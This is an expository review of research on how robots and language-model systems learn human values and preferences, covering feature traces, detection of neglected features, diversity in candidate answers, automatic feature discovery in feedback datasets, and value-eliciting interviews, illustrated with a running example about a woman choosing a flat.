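The person normally starts each trace where the feature is strongest and ends it where the feature is absent, so training also pushes all the starting points towards one value and all the end points towards another. If she can't start and end a trace at those extremes, she can rate the feature's strength at each end from 0 to 10.

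A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 pairs, so ten traces give more than 7,400 comparisons. A person who chooses between two options gives one. The comparisons within a trace are far from independent, so ten traces provide less information than 7,400 separate answers would. But traces also don't require anyone to put exact numbers on a feature, which people do unreliably, as Bobu and colleagues note in their 2022 paper.

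The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then returns to the correction it couldn't explain and changes the weights in the direction of that correction. Ana could teach nearness to family in a similar way by starting next door to her family on a map and moving outwards. The observer could then refit her old choices with both features. With enough old choices, this would give the true weights of 1 and 2 without Ana having to choose between any more flats.

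Teaching a missing feature works only if the feature depends on something the learner has recorded. The observer may have Ana's addresses without having listed distance from her family as a feature, and the robot had data on the laptop's position before it had a feature for avoiding it. A robot with no information about temperature could not learn to avoid hot surfaces from any number of traces.

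### How well people taught the robot

Bobu and colleagues first had someone who understood the algorithm teach six features to a real robot arm. Some were simple, such as distance from the table or keeping a cup upright. A harder one was staying away from a person, with more distance in front than at the side. They compared the learned features with the intended ones at 10,000 arm positions, many far from any trace. After ten traces, most learned features closely resembled the intended ones, and they generally improved with more. The worst result was for a feature that penalised collisions with two objects and, less strongly, passing between them.

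They also found it surprisingly hard to train the network on positions and orientations together, because it picked up accidental correlations between them. The reported results therefore come from networks that received only positions or only orientations. So the designer still had to know something about the missing feature to choose the right kind of input.

The next experiment tested whether a taught feature leads to a better reward function. In each of three tasks, the robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked one that mattered. Bobu and colleagues compared feature traces with a method that trains a neural network on demonstrations of the task. The network also received the two known features, and its demonstrations contained more recorded states than the traces did. The reward functions learned with traces were closer to the true ones at every amount of data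 and improved as data increased, while the network's showed no consistent improvement.

The test favoured the traces in one respect, because the true reward was a weighted sum of the known features and the missing one, as the robot assumed. Bobu and colleagues also accept that the network might do as well with more demonstrations, though these would take more effort from the person giving them.

In the user study, 12 people taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, because the pandemic ruled out sessions with the real robot. They practised on one feature and then gave ten traces for each of the three. Their features were on average less accurate than an expert's, though not significantly, and far more accurate than those of an untrained network. An expert, rather than the participants, gave the corrections that taught the robot how to combine the features. The resulting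 reward functions were more accurate than those a neural network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot.

All 12 participants had a technical background, and 11 were men. More importantly, the researchers told them which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, as they might when grabbing a robot's arm because something looks wrong. They also doubt that people would know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. Ana could trace a path away from her family's house, but it is less clear how she would trace one from a fair division of chores to an unfair one.

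The 2022 paper by Bobu and colleagues extends the approach to robots that start with no features. A person teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates the task to show how the features combine. This usually worked better than learning directly from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

### Extending the list without traces

A system can also learn an extra feature from ordinary choices. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz, Maleki and colleagues kept the hand-written features for simulated driving, added one computed by a neural network, and trained the network on people's choices between pairs of drives. The added feature improved predictions of those choices. Unlike with feature traces, people don't have to know what is missing or how to show it.

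However, choices reflect everything a person cares about at once. If an observer gave such a network the addresses of the flats Ana had seen, it could learn a feature for nearness to family alone. But it could equally learn one that mixed nearness to family with commute, because the predictions would be the same once the other weights had adjusted. In the second case, the observer would know that something about the address mattered, but the feature wouldn't represent any single value. A trace gives a feature a clearer meaning because the person who made the trace knows what she was trying to show.

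An economist could instead add a neural network's output directly to a logit model:

R(a) = w · commute(a) + g(address(a))

Here g is a flexible function meant to capture whatever the commute leaves out. This model can predict choices well, but w may become meaningless, because an address determines the commute and g can therefore reproduce the commute feature by itself. A model with a commute weight of 1 and a g that covers only nearness to family makes the same predictions as one with a commute weight of 0 and a g that covers both. The usual solution is to give g only variables that don't determine the listed features. For Ana, that would mean withholding the address, but the address is the only record of how far she would live from her family.

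The neural network in the robot experiments learned from demonstrations without any feature list. It can use anything the sensors record, including things a designer might have forgotten to list. But it needs more data, and nobody can read a person's values from its parameters.

Researchers can also ask people why they made their choices. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask which features make one behaviour preferable to another. Like the explanations and separate value judgements in earlier sections, the answers show whether a person chose a box for its size or its colour. Someone still has to decide which features people can name. If Ana took a flat with a longer commute and the commute was the only feature listed, she would have to say that it wasn't her reason. A form that made her tick a listed feature would record a false reason, whereas a space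 for other reasons would at least give researchers a useful warning that a feature may be missing.

### Asking about features that demonstrations neglect

Two papers from 2026 deal with a related problem. The robot's list of candidate features includes everything relevant, but a person's demonstrations may give little information about some of them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu give the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and her distance from a nearby laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to attend to it.

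Merker and colleagues represent this by replacing the single β with a separate one for each feature:

P(behaviour | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ)

If β₂ is 0, every value of w₂ makes the demonstrations equally probable, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't reveal what w₂ is.

The robot finds neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature that the person controls carefully should vary little. Since some features naturally vary more than others, the robot compares this variation with that in simulated demonstrations where the controlled features are known. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about, asks for more demonstrations that take that feature into account, and uses them mainly to estimate the feature's weight. A language model removes irrelevant features beforehand so that the robot doesn't ask about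 every object on the table.

In simulations, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and then received up to five more. When the initial demonstrations neglected one feature, the robot recovered the true reward better by asking about the features it had identified than by asking about random ones. The gain was small when the neglected feature was the distance from the table, because robots that did well on the other features also did fairly well on that one.

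Merker and colleagues then tested the explanations with 12 people and a real robot arm. Every participant gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task as learned so far, and after the robot had named the feature it was unsure about. As a share of the range of possible rewards, the true reward of the robot's preferred movements rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when participants watched the robot perform. People who had only watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had trouble with.

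The improvement came mostly from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all the demonstrations equally for every feature, the named-feature condition's result fell from +0.021 to −0.017. When they used the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. But a robot can justify that weighting only if it has told the person what to focus on.

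Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the participants' workload. Five participants preferred having the feature named, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. The study didn't test whether the robot could detect neglected features in human demonstrations, because the researchers made sure it always named the right one.

In October, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with questions that ask a person to choose between two movements. The robot first sorts the candidate features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, discards what they seemed to show about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. The result is its prior when it starts asking questions. It picks the question it expects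 to be most informative each time, so it mostly asks about the neglected features.

Merker and colleagues compared this new prior in simulation with the standard method, which starts from everything the demonstrations seemed to show. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the new prior gave a 13.0 per cent higher reward after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest difference, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in a task where the robot carried a utensil near a stove and a person. The new prior did worse when the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, because the robot then discarded good information and had to ask for it again.

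The robot could also tell the person to consider only the neglected features when she answered. This helped at first, but when just one feature had been neglected, the learned reward function later got worse. An answer about one feature alone doesn't show how much of another feature the person would give up for it. If Ana compared flats only by commute, the observer would learn that she prefers a short commute, but not how much closer to her family a flat would have to be to make up for a long one.

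Another 12 people answered ten questions per task about simulated coffee-carrying, with and without the new prior and with and without an explanation. The prior and the explanation both significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more alongside the other. Participants found the questions easier to answer with an explanation and reported a lower workload, but their rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly. Some disliked having to focus on one feature when they wanted to balance several. As in the earlier study, the researchers told the robot which features had been neglected.

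Participants rated the physical demand of choosing at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for guiding an arm by hand in the earlier study. The two studies had different participants, and the difference in overall workload was not significant.

Neither method can discover a feature that is missing from the candidate list. Suppose Ana shows such a system ten flats she would take, all close to her family but with very different commutes. The system will detect that the commutes vary and query her about them, whether or not distance from family is a candidate. If it is a candidate, the system can also detect that she consistently keeps that distance short. If it isn't, Ana will answer that she prefers a short commute, and the system will have no way to explain why she keeps choosing flats with long ones.

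## Finding unlisted values in preference data and in people's own words

Suppose an observer shows Ana only pairs of flats that are equally far from her family. Her choices reveal her true commute weight of 1, but not whether or how much she values living near her family, because both flats in each pair get the same reward for nearness. Adding nearness to the feature list would not help, and neither would a million more such pairs. If 5 in every 100 pairs differed in nearness, only those 5 would provide evidence about the weight on nearness.

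An observer can infer a value from people's choices only if the options differ on that value. Someone who already knows which feature is missing can demonstrate it instead, as people did with feature traces. If nobody knows what is missing, the observer can look for unlisted values in choices between more varied options, or ask people what they care about.

### Answers that are too much alike

When people judge chatbot answers, a language model has usually written all the options. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model rarely writes the religious answer, people's judgements can't reveal who would have preferred it.

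To see how far models' answers fall short of what people want, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from the language model Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension. Most requests used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

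In every country, people's average positions were most concentrated near the middle but varied widely, with a substantial share in each of the four quadrants. The main analysis excludes the times people picked the ordinary Llama answer, so it describes only their preferences among the selected answers.

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' average scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quadrant. Only 41 per cent of people had scores at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The rest preferred answers that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any model typically gave.

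A model whose answers are secular on average could still write a traditional one now and then, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at sets of four answers, which is usually the most that people see at once. When a model wrote the four answers independently, only 15 per cent of sets contained a traditional answer and 30 per cent contained one that emphasised security. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably help.

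Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by asking one model to write four answers together that represent diverse values. This raised the two figures to 60 and 53 per cent, even though neither dimension appears in the instruction.

To test the effect on learning, the researchers took the prompts from PRISM and compared three sets of candidate answers: the originals, which came from 21 models, answers Llama wrote independently, and answers Llama wrote with the diversity instruction. GPT-4o played an annotator who always favoured one value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained language models on its choices. With either set of independent answers, the trained models expressed that value better than the untrained ones only about half the time, roughly what chance would give.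 With the diverse answers, they did so about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

GPT-4o also did the final scoring, and it agreed with hand-written labels only 86 per cent of the time on one dimension and 78 per cent on the other. Zhang and colleagues reply that GPT-4o scored all three sets, so the comparison between them still holds. A bigger limitation is that the simulated annotator always judged by a single value, whereas individual weights have so far improved predictions for real people very little. The answers are also diverse only by Llama's standards, and almost half of the sets still had no answer that emphasised security.

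Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to collect the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 people from the five countries made 233,319 comparisons. For each opening prompt, three of the four answers were generated with the diversity instruction and the fourth was an ordinary Llama answer. Annotators explained their choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

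### Discovering features in the data

Even when the options in a dataset vary, someone still has to identify how they differ. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents WIMHF, a method that does this without a feature list written in advance. The paper distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired answers differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict people's choices.

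The first step is to turn each answer into an embedding, a long row of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's row from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 components, which become the features. It can use only about four components per pair, which encourages each one to capture a recognisable contrast, such as one answer having emojis and the other none. This step does not use data about which answer people chose.

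Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the contrast in a few words. As a check, a smaller model uses only this description to judge which answer in each of 300 other pairs has more of the feature. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's actual values.

The last step is a logit regression of people's choices on each feature in turn:

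P(A rather than B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and β measures how strongly people favour or avoid the feature. The formula includes length because people in many datasets prefer longer answers.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and used all the features together to predict choices. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random pair in which people chose A above a random pair in which they chose B. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. On average, the features recovered 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84 per cent of the improvement from using the embeddings directly. As with other learned lists, the part they miss could include values that matter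 to only a few people.

The features are also somewhat related to the reasons people give. For 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, a language model compared the annotator's written explanation with the pair's four active features. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 33 per cent for four inactive features chosen at random.

These are some of the preferences the method found. HH-RLHF is a collection of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the Reddit data come from users' votes on comments:

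| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in how often people choose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| LM Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LM Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
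| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps instead of a change of attitude | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Some of these preferences conflict. LM Arena's voters dislike refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators dislike answers that comply with harmful requests, so mixing the two datasets trains the reward model on contradictory preferences. The features also support Zhang and colleagues' point about variation. PRISM's answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question, whereas Community Alignment's differ more in the values and topics they bring up.

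The sustainability result shows why a feature's name can mislead. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that people were rejecting answers that brought up sustainability when the question had nothing to do with it. Hostility to environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The regression controls for length but not for relevance, so it gives sustainability a weight that belongs to a missing feature, as happened with Ana's commute. A reward model trained on these choices might penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

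A preference found in the data also may not be one that a system should act on. In LM Arena, voters often chose an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and its other abilities did not measurably decline. Reversing the labels overrules the voters, and so involves deciding whose values should count.

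For personalisation, Movva and colleagues looked for features whose weights vary most between annotators in Community Alignment. The weight on whether an answer uses paragraphs or bulleted lists varied most, by a clear margin. Most people prefer lists, but the researchers estimate that 18 per cent prefer paragraphs. Fitting a personal weight for this feature, using up to 16 of a person's conversations, improved the AUC on their other conversations by up to 1.1 per cent. The gain is small, but because the features have names, a developer can personalise the layout of answers without personalising their political content.

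### Features that a language model proposes

WIMHF needs a large dataset. For a new user, a system could instead ask a language model what people tend to care about, then learn the user's weights from a few choices. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) tries this with news recommendations. Its method, OPEN, uses GPT-4 to list ten topics that might affect which article someone reads, such as politics, sport or food, and to rank them by likely interest.

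Each question compares two imaginary articles that cover two topics each. There are 990 such comparisons, and OPEN picks the one whose answer should be most informative. GPT-4 phrases the question and adds two sample headlines. After each answer, OPEN updates its estimate of the user's weights on the topics, as in Bayesian IRL. To predict a choice between real articles, GPT-4 scores each article on the ten topics and OPEN applies the weights.

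Handa and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each version of the system. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two *New York Times* articles 15 times. The researchers scored each version by how much its predictions improved during the questioning, giving extra credit for early improvement. OPEN did better than versions in which GPT-4 chose the questions, made the predictions or did both. Even with the same questions and answers, OPEN's explicit weights predicted choices better than GPT-4 did. Showing people the raw feature values instead of a worded question significantly worsened the results.

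*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the options before it proposes any features. Every user answers the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions by picking one of several responses to each. GPT-4o is given all the questions and possible responses, but nobody's choices, and proposes 20 features, such as how humorous a response is. A smaller language model then scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature. When that model assigns probability to more than one score, FaST uses their probability-weighted average. The only remaining unknowns are each user's 20 feature weights, which a logit model estimates from her choices.

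Thonet and colleagues built two datasets to test this. In DnD, ten fantasy characters each choose among three actions in 129 situations. In ELIP, eight users each choose among four explanations for 100 questions. The methods learned from 64 choices per character in DnD and 50 per user in ELIP. This is how often they predicted new choices correctly when they all used the same small model, Phi-4-Mini:

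| Method | DnD | ELIP |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Language model with the past choices in its prompt | 45.5% | 30.0% |
| The same, but describing the user before predicting | 43.7% | 37.5% |
| Conventional reward model for each user | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| Earlier feature-based method, given FaST's features | 66.5% | 72.8% |
| FaST | 69.4% | 75.3% |

FaST's lead over the conventional reward model depended on which small language model was used. With Llama-3.2-3B instead of Phi-4-Mini, the lead fell to 1.3 points on DnD and 0.1 on ELIP. FaST also needs far less computation. Fitting the weights for all eight ELIP users took about 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while training the conventional reward models took about 50 minutes on a specialised chip.

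### Whose idea of what matters?

OPEN's list reflects GPT-4's idea of a typical reader by design. GPT-4 writes the list before any user has answered a question, and is instructed to include only the most important topics. The list has no features for humour or political slant, and its topics are broad. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* that someone who likes articles about tennis may follow the professional game or may want to improve their own serve. OPEN would put both kinds of article under sport.

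GPT-4's ranking also affects the estimates, because OPEN assumes that people differ most on the topics at the top. The initial spread of the weight on the last topic is at most a tenth of the spread for the first. Suppose the two spreads are 1.2 and 0.12, and a user's answers, taken alone, suggest a weight of 2 with a standard error of 1. By a simple normal approximation, the system would estimate her weight at 1.18 if the topic ranked first but at 0.03 if it ranked last. A user who cares strongly about a low-ranked topic would therefore have to answer many more questions before the estimate reflected it.

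FaST's features come from the questionnaire responses, so they depend on how those responses vary. GPT-4o wrote the responses, so a value it seldom expresses could be missing from both the options and the feature list. One DnD character, an aggressive barbarian named Grog, seems to have had this problem. A language model judged how well actions suited each character, and the best of the available actions scored 2.87 out of 5 for Grog, compared with an average of 3.46 across all characters. After FaST learned Grog's weights and trained a model on them, the model's new actions scored 3.30. Learned weights can therefore lead to better actions than the available options, but the improvement is limited to listed features.

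Thonet and colleagues' experiments could not show whether the list leaves out things that people care about, because GPT-4o also made all the simulated users' choices. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people's preferences about articles and email addresses well, but not their moral judgements. Zhang and colleagues' survey found that models' default answers cover only part of what people want, which is indirect evidence that the list does leave things out. A more direct test would be to ask people for their reasons before showing them a list, then count how many of those reasons the list omits.

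Handa and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed list is a limitation and suggest that a future system could look for new features as its uncertainty grows. That would help when a missing feature makes choices look random, but not when the system attributes the missing feature's effect to a listed one.

### Asking people directly

Li and colleagues replaced the feature list with interviews in which GPT-4 asks people about their preferences. They call this generative active task elicitation (GATE). Depending on the version, GPT-4 invents examples for the person to judge, asks yes-or-no questions, or asks open-ended questions, such as what hobbies they enjoy and why. GPT-4 then reads the whole conversation and predicts the person's decisions in new cases. The person can bring up anything they like, but GATE produces no weights to inspect.

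They tested it with 388 people on three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. Each participant spent five minutes on the interview or an alternative, such as writing a paragraph about their preferences. The researchers then measured the probability GPT-4 assigned to each participant's actual decisions, and how quickly that probability rose.

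GATE beat the written paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons on this measure. The yes-or-no version beat them on all three tasks, although the study was too small to establish this for the moral task. For articles, open-ended questions also worked significantly better than having people label existing articles. For email, only the invented examples did significantly better than asking nothing. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

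Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use interviews to get more specific descriptions of values. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and that matter to her for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a friend may want it to be open and to feel intimate, but only the wish for intimacy reflects a value. GPT-4 conducts the interviews, asking each person about choices she has made or people she admires until it can write a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of what she pays attention to.

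One word can lead to several cards. Klingefjord and colleagues show three for honesty: one about matching claims to the evidence, one about avoiding misunderstandings, and one about staying true to oneself. Separate cards make it easier to notice when people use the same word for different things.

Their case study involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot and described what the chatbot should consider when replying. One request came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a boy who wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a values card, including some who had begun with a slogan.

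GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives a value more credit if the values that point to it have many arrows pointing to them. On the abortion question, a value from someone who had considered an abortion rose in this ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only votes.

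Most participants (89.1 per cent) felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. These figures measure satisfaction with the process, not whether a chatbot trained on the graph would act as the participants want. Klingefjord and colleagues leave that training to future work. The graph records which of two values is wiser in a situation, but not how much of one a person would give up for the other.

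### What stated values add, and how they can mislead

If the observer asked Ana why she had turned down a flat five minutes from her office, she would mention her family. She could mention them even if all the flats she had seen were equally far from them. People can therefore state values that their choices among the available options could not reveal, and can explain what they mean by a word such as "honesty".

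People's own words are less useful for finding weights. Handa and colleagues asked their participants to rank the ten news topics by importance, and these rankings predicted their choices worse than the weights OPEN had learned. Predictions also got worse when the researchers reduced OPEN's own weights to a ranking, so part of the problem is that a ranking leaves out how much more one topic matters than the next. Ana could name the missing feature, and its weight could be estimated from her choices.

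What people say may also not match what they do. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. The researchers conclude that people may not fully understand their own preferences, especially on technical matters. An interviewer can catch some of these contradictions by asking about specific cases, which may be why invented examples worked best for email addresses.

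An interviewer can also influence the answers. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared the later decisions of people whom GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and saw no shift. But each group had only 20 to 30 people, so the comparison could have missed a small shift. It could also have missed shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out. In Handa and colleagues' study, one participant complained that the chatbot asking open-ended questions ignored much of her input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

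The risk is greater with a moral graph, because GPT-4 writes each story to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues call this susceptibility to model bias an obvious drawback, but they also think participants can make a better-informed judgement after reading the reasoning behind a change. Participants could edit their own cards until they were satisfied and answer "no" or "not sure" about a story. Those who began with ideological statements felt as well represented as everyone else, which Klingefjord and colleagues take as evidence that the interviews did not impose another ideology on them.

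However, a persuasive interviewer might also leave people satisfied. A better test would be to show some participants a story in which the change runs the other way. If they found that change wise too, their judgment would be largely due to the story.

### Inferring values from other values

Neither choices nor interviews can cover everything a person cares about. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that a system could fill many of the gaps by reasoning from values it already knows. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom. He can infer this without having seen the cousin avoid scorpions, because almost everyone values their health and a scorpion threatens it.

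The idea is that people value many things because of what those things lead to. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + [sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects]

where r(o) is what the person cares about in o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus the same expected value if o doesn't occur. The probabilities are the person's own beliefs.

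Suppose Ana wants to live near her family only so that she can see her mother every week, and these visits are worth 4 to her. She thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of managing them from a nearby flat and a 40 per cent chance from one farther away. Living nearby is then worth 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.4 = 2, which is the weight she has had all along. If a new railway line made weekly visits 90 per cent likely from anywhere in town, living nearby would be worth nothing extra. A letting service that knew her reason could then stop choosing longer commutes to put her near her mother, but one that knew only her weight of 2 would continue.

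An observer can also infer a more basic value from a less basic one. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, an observer can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have neglected such inferences because a utility function represents how much someone values each outcome but not that she values one for the sake of another. An observer using standard IRL might conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. Even an observer who can represent her reasons has to choose among them, because she might have wanted the vaccine only because her employer required it.

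De Font-Reaulx reports no experiment. He cites people's routine predictions of what strangers value and neuroscience research that explains motivation as the brain's calculation of expected value. This evidence makes it plausible that many values depend on more basic ones, but it doesn't show that a machine could work out the connections from limited data. The system would also need another source for the basic values. If it doesn't know that Ana wants to see her mother, it can't derive that wish from her dislike of commuting.

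De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do when a value rests on a false belief. His example is a person who wants to smoke only because she thinks it barely affects her health. A system that understood this could help her smoke, as she wants, or act on what she would want if she knew the risks.
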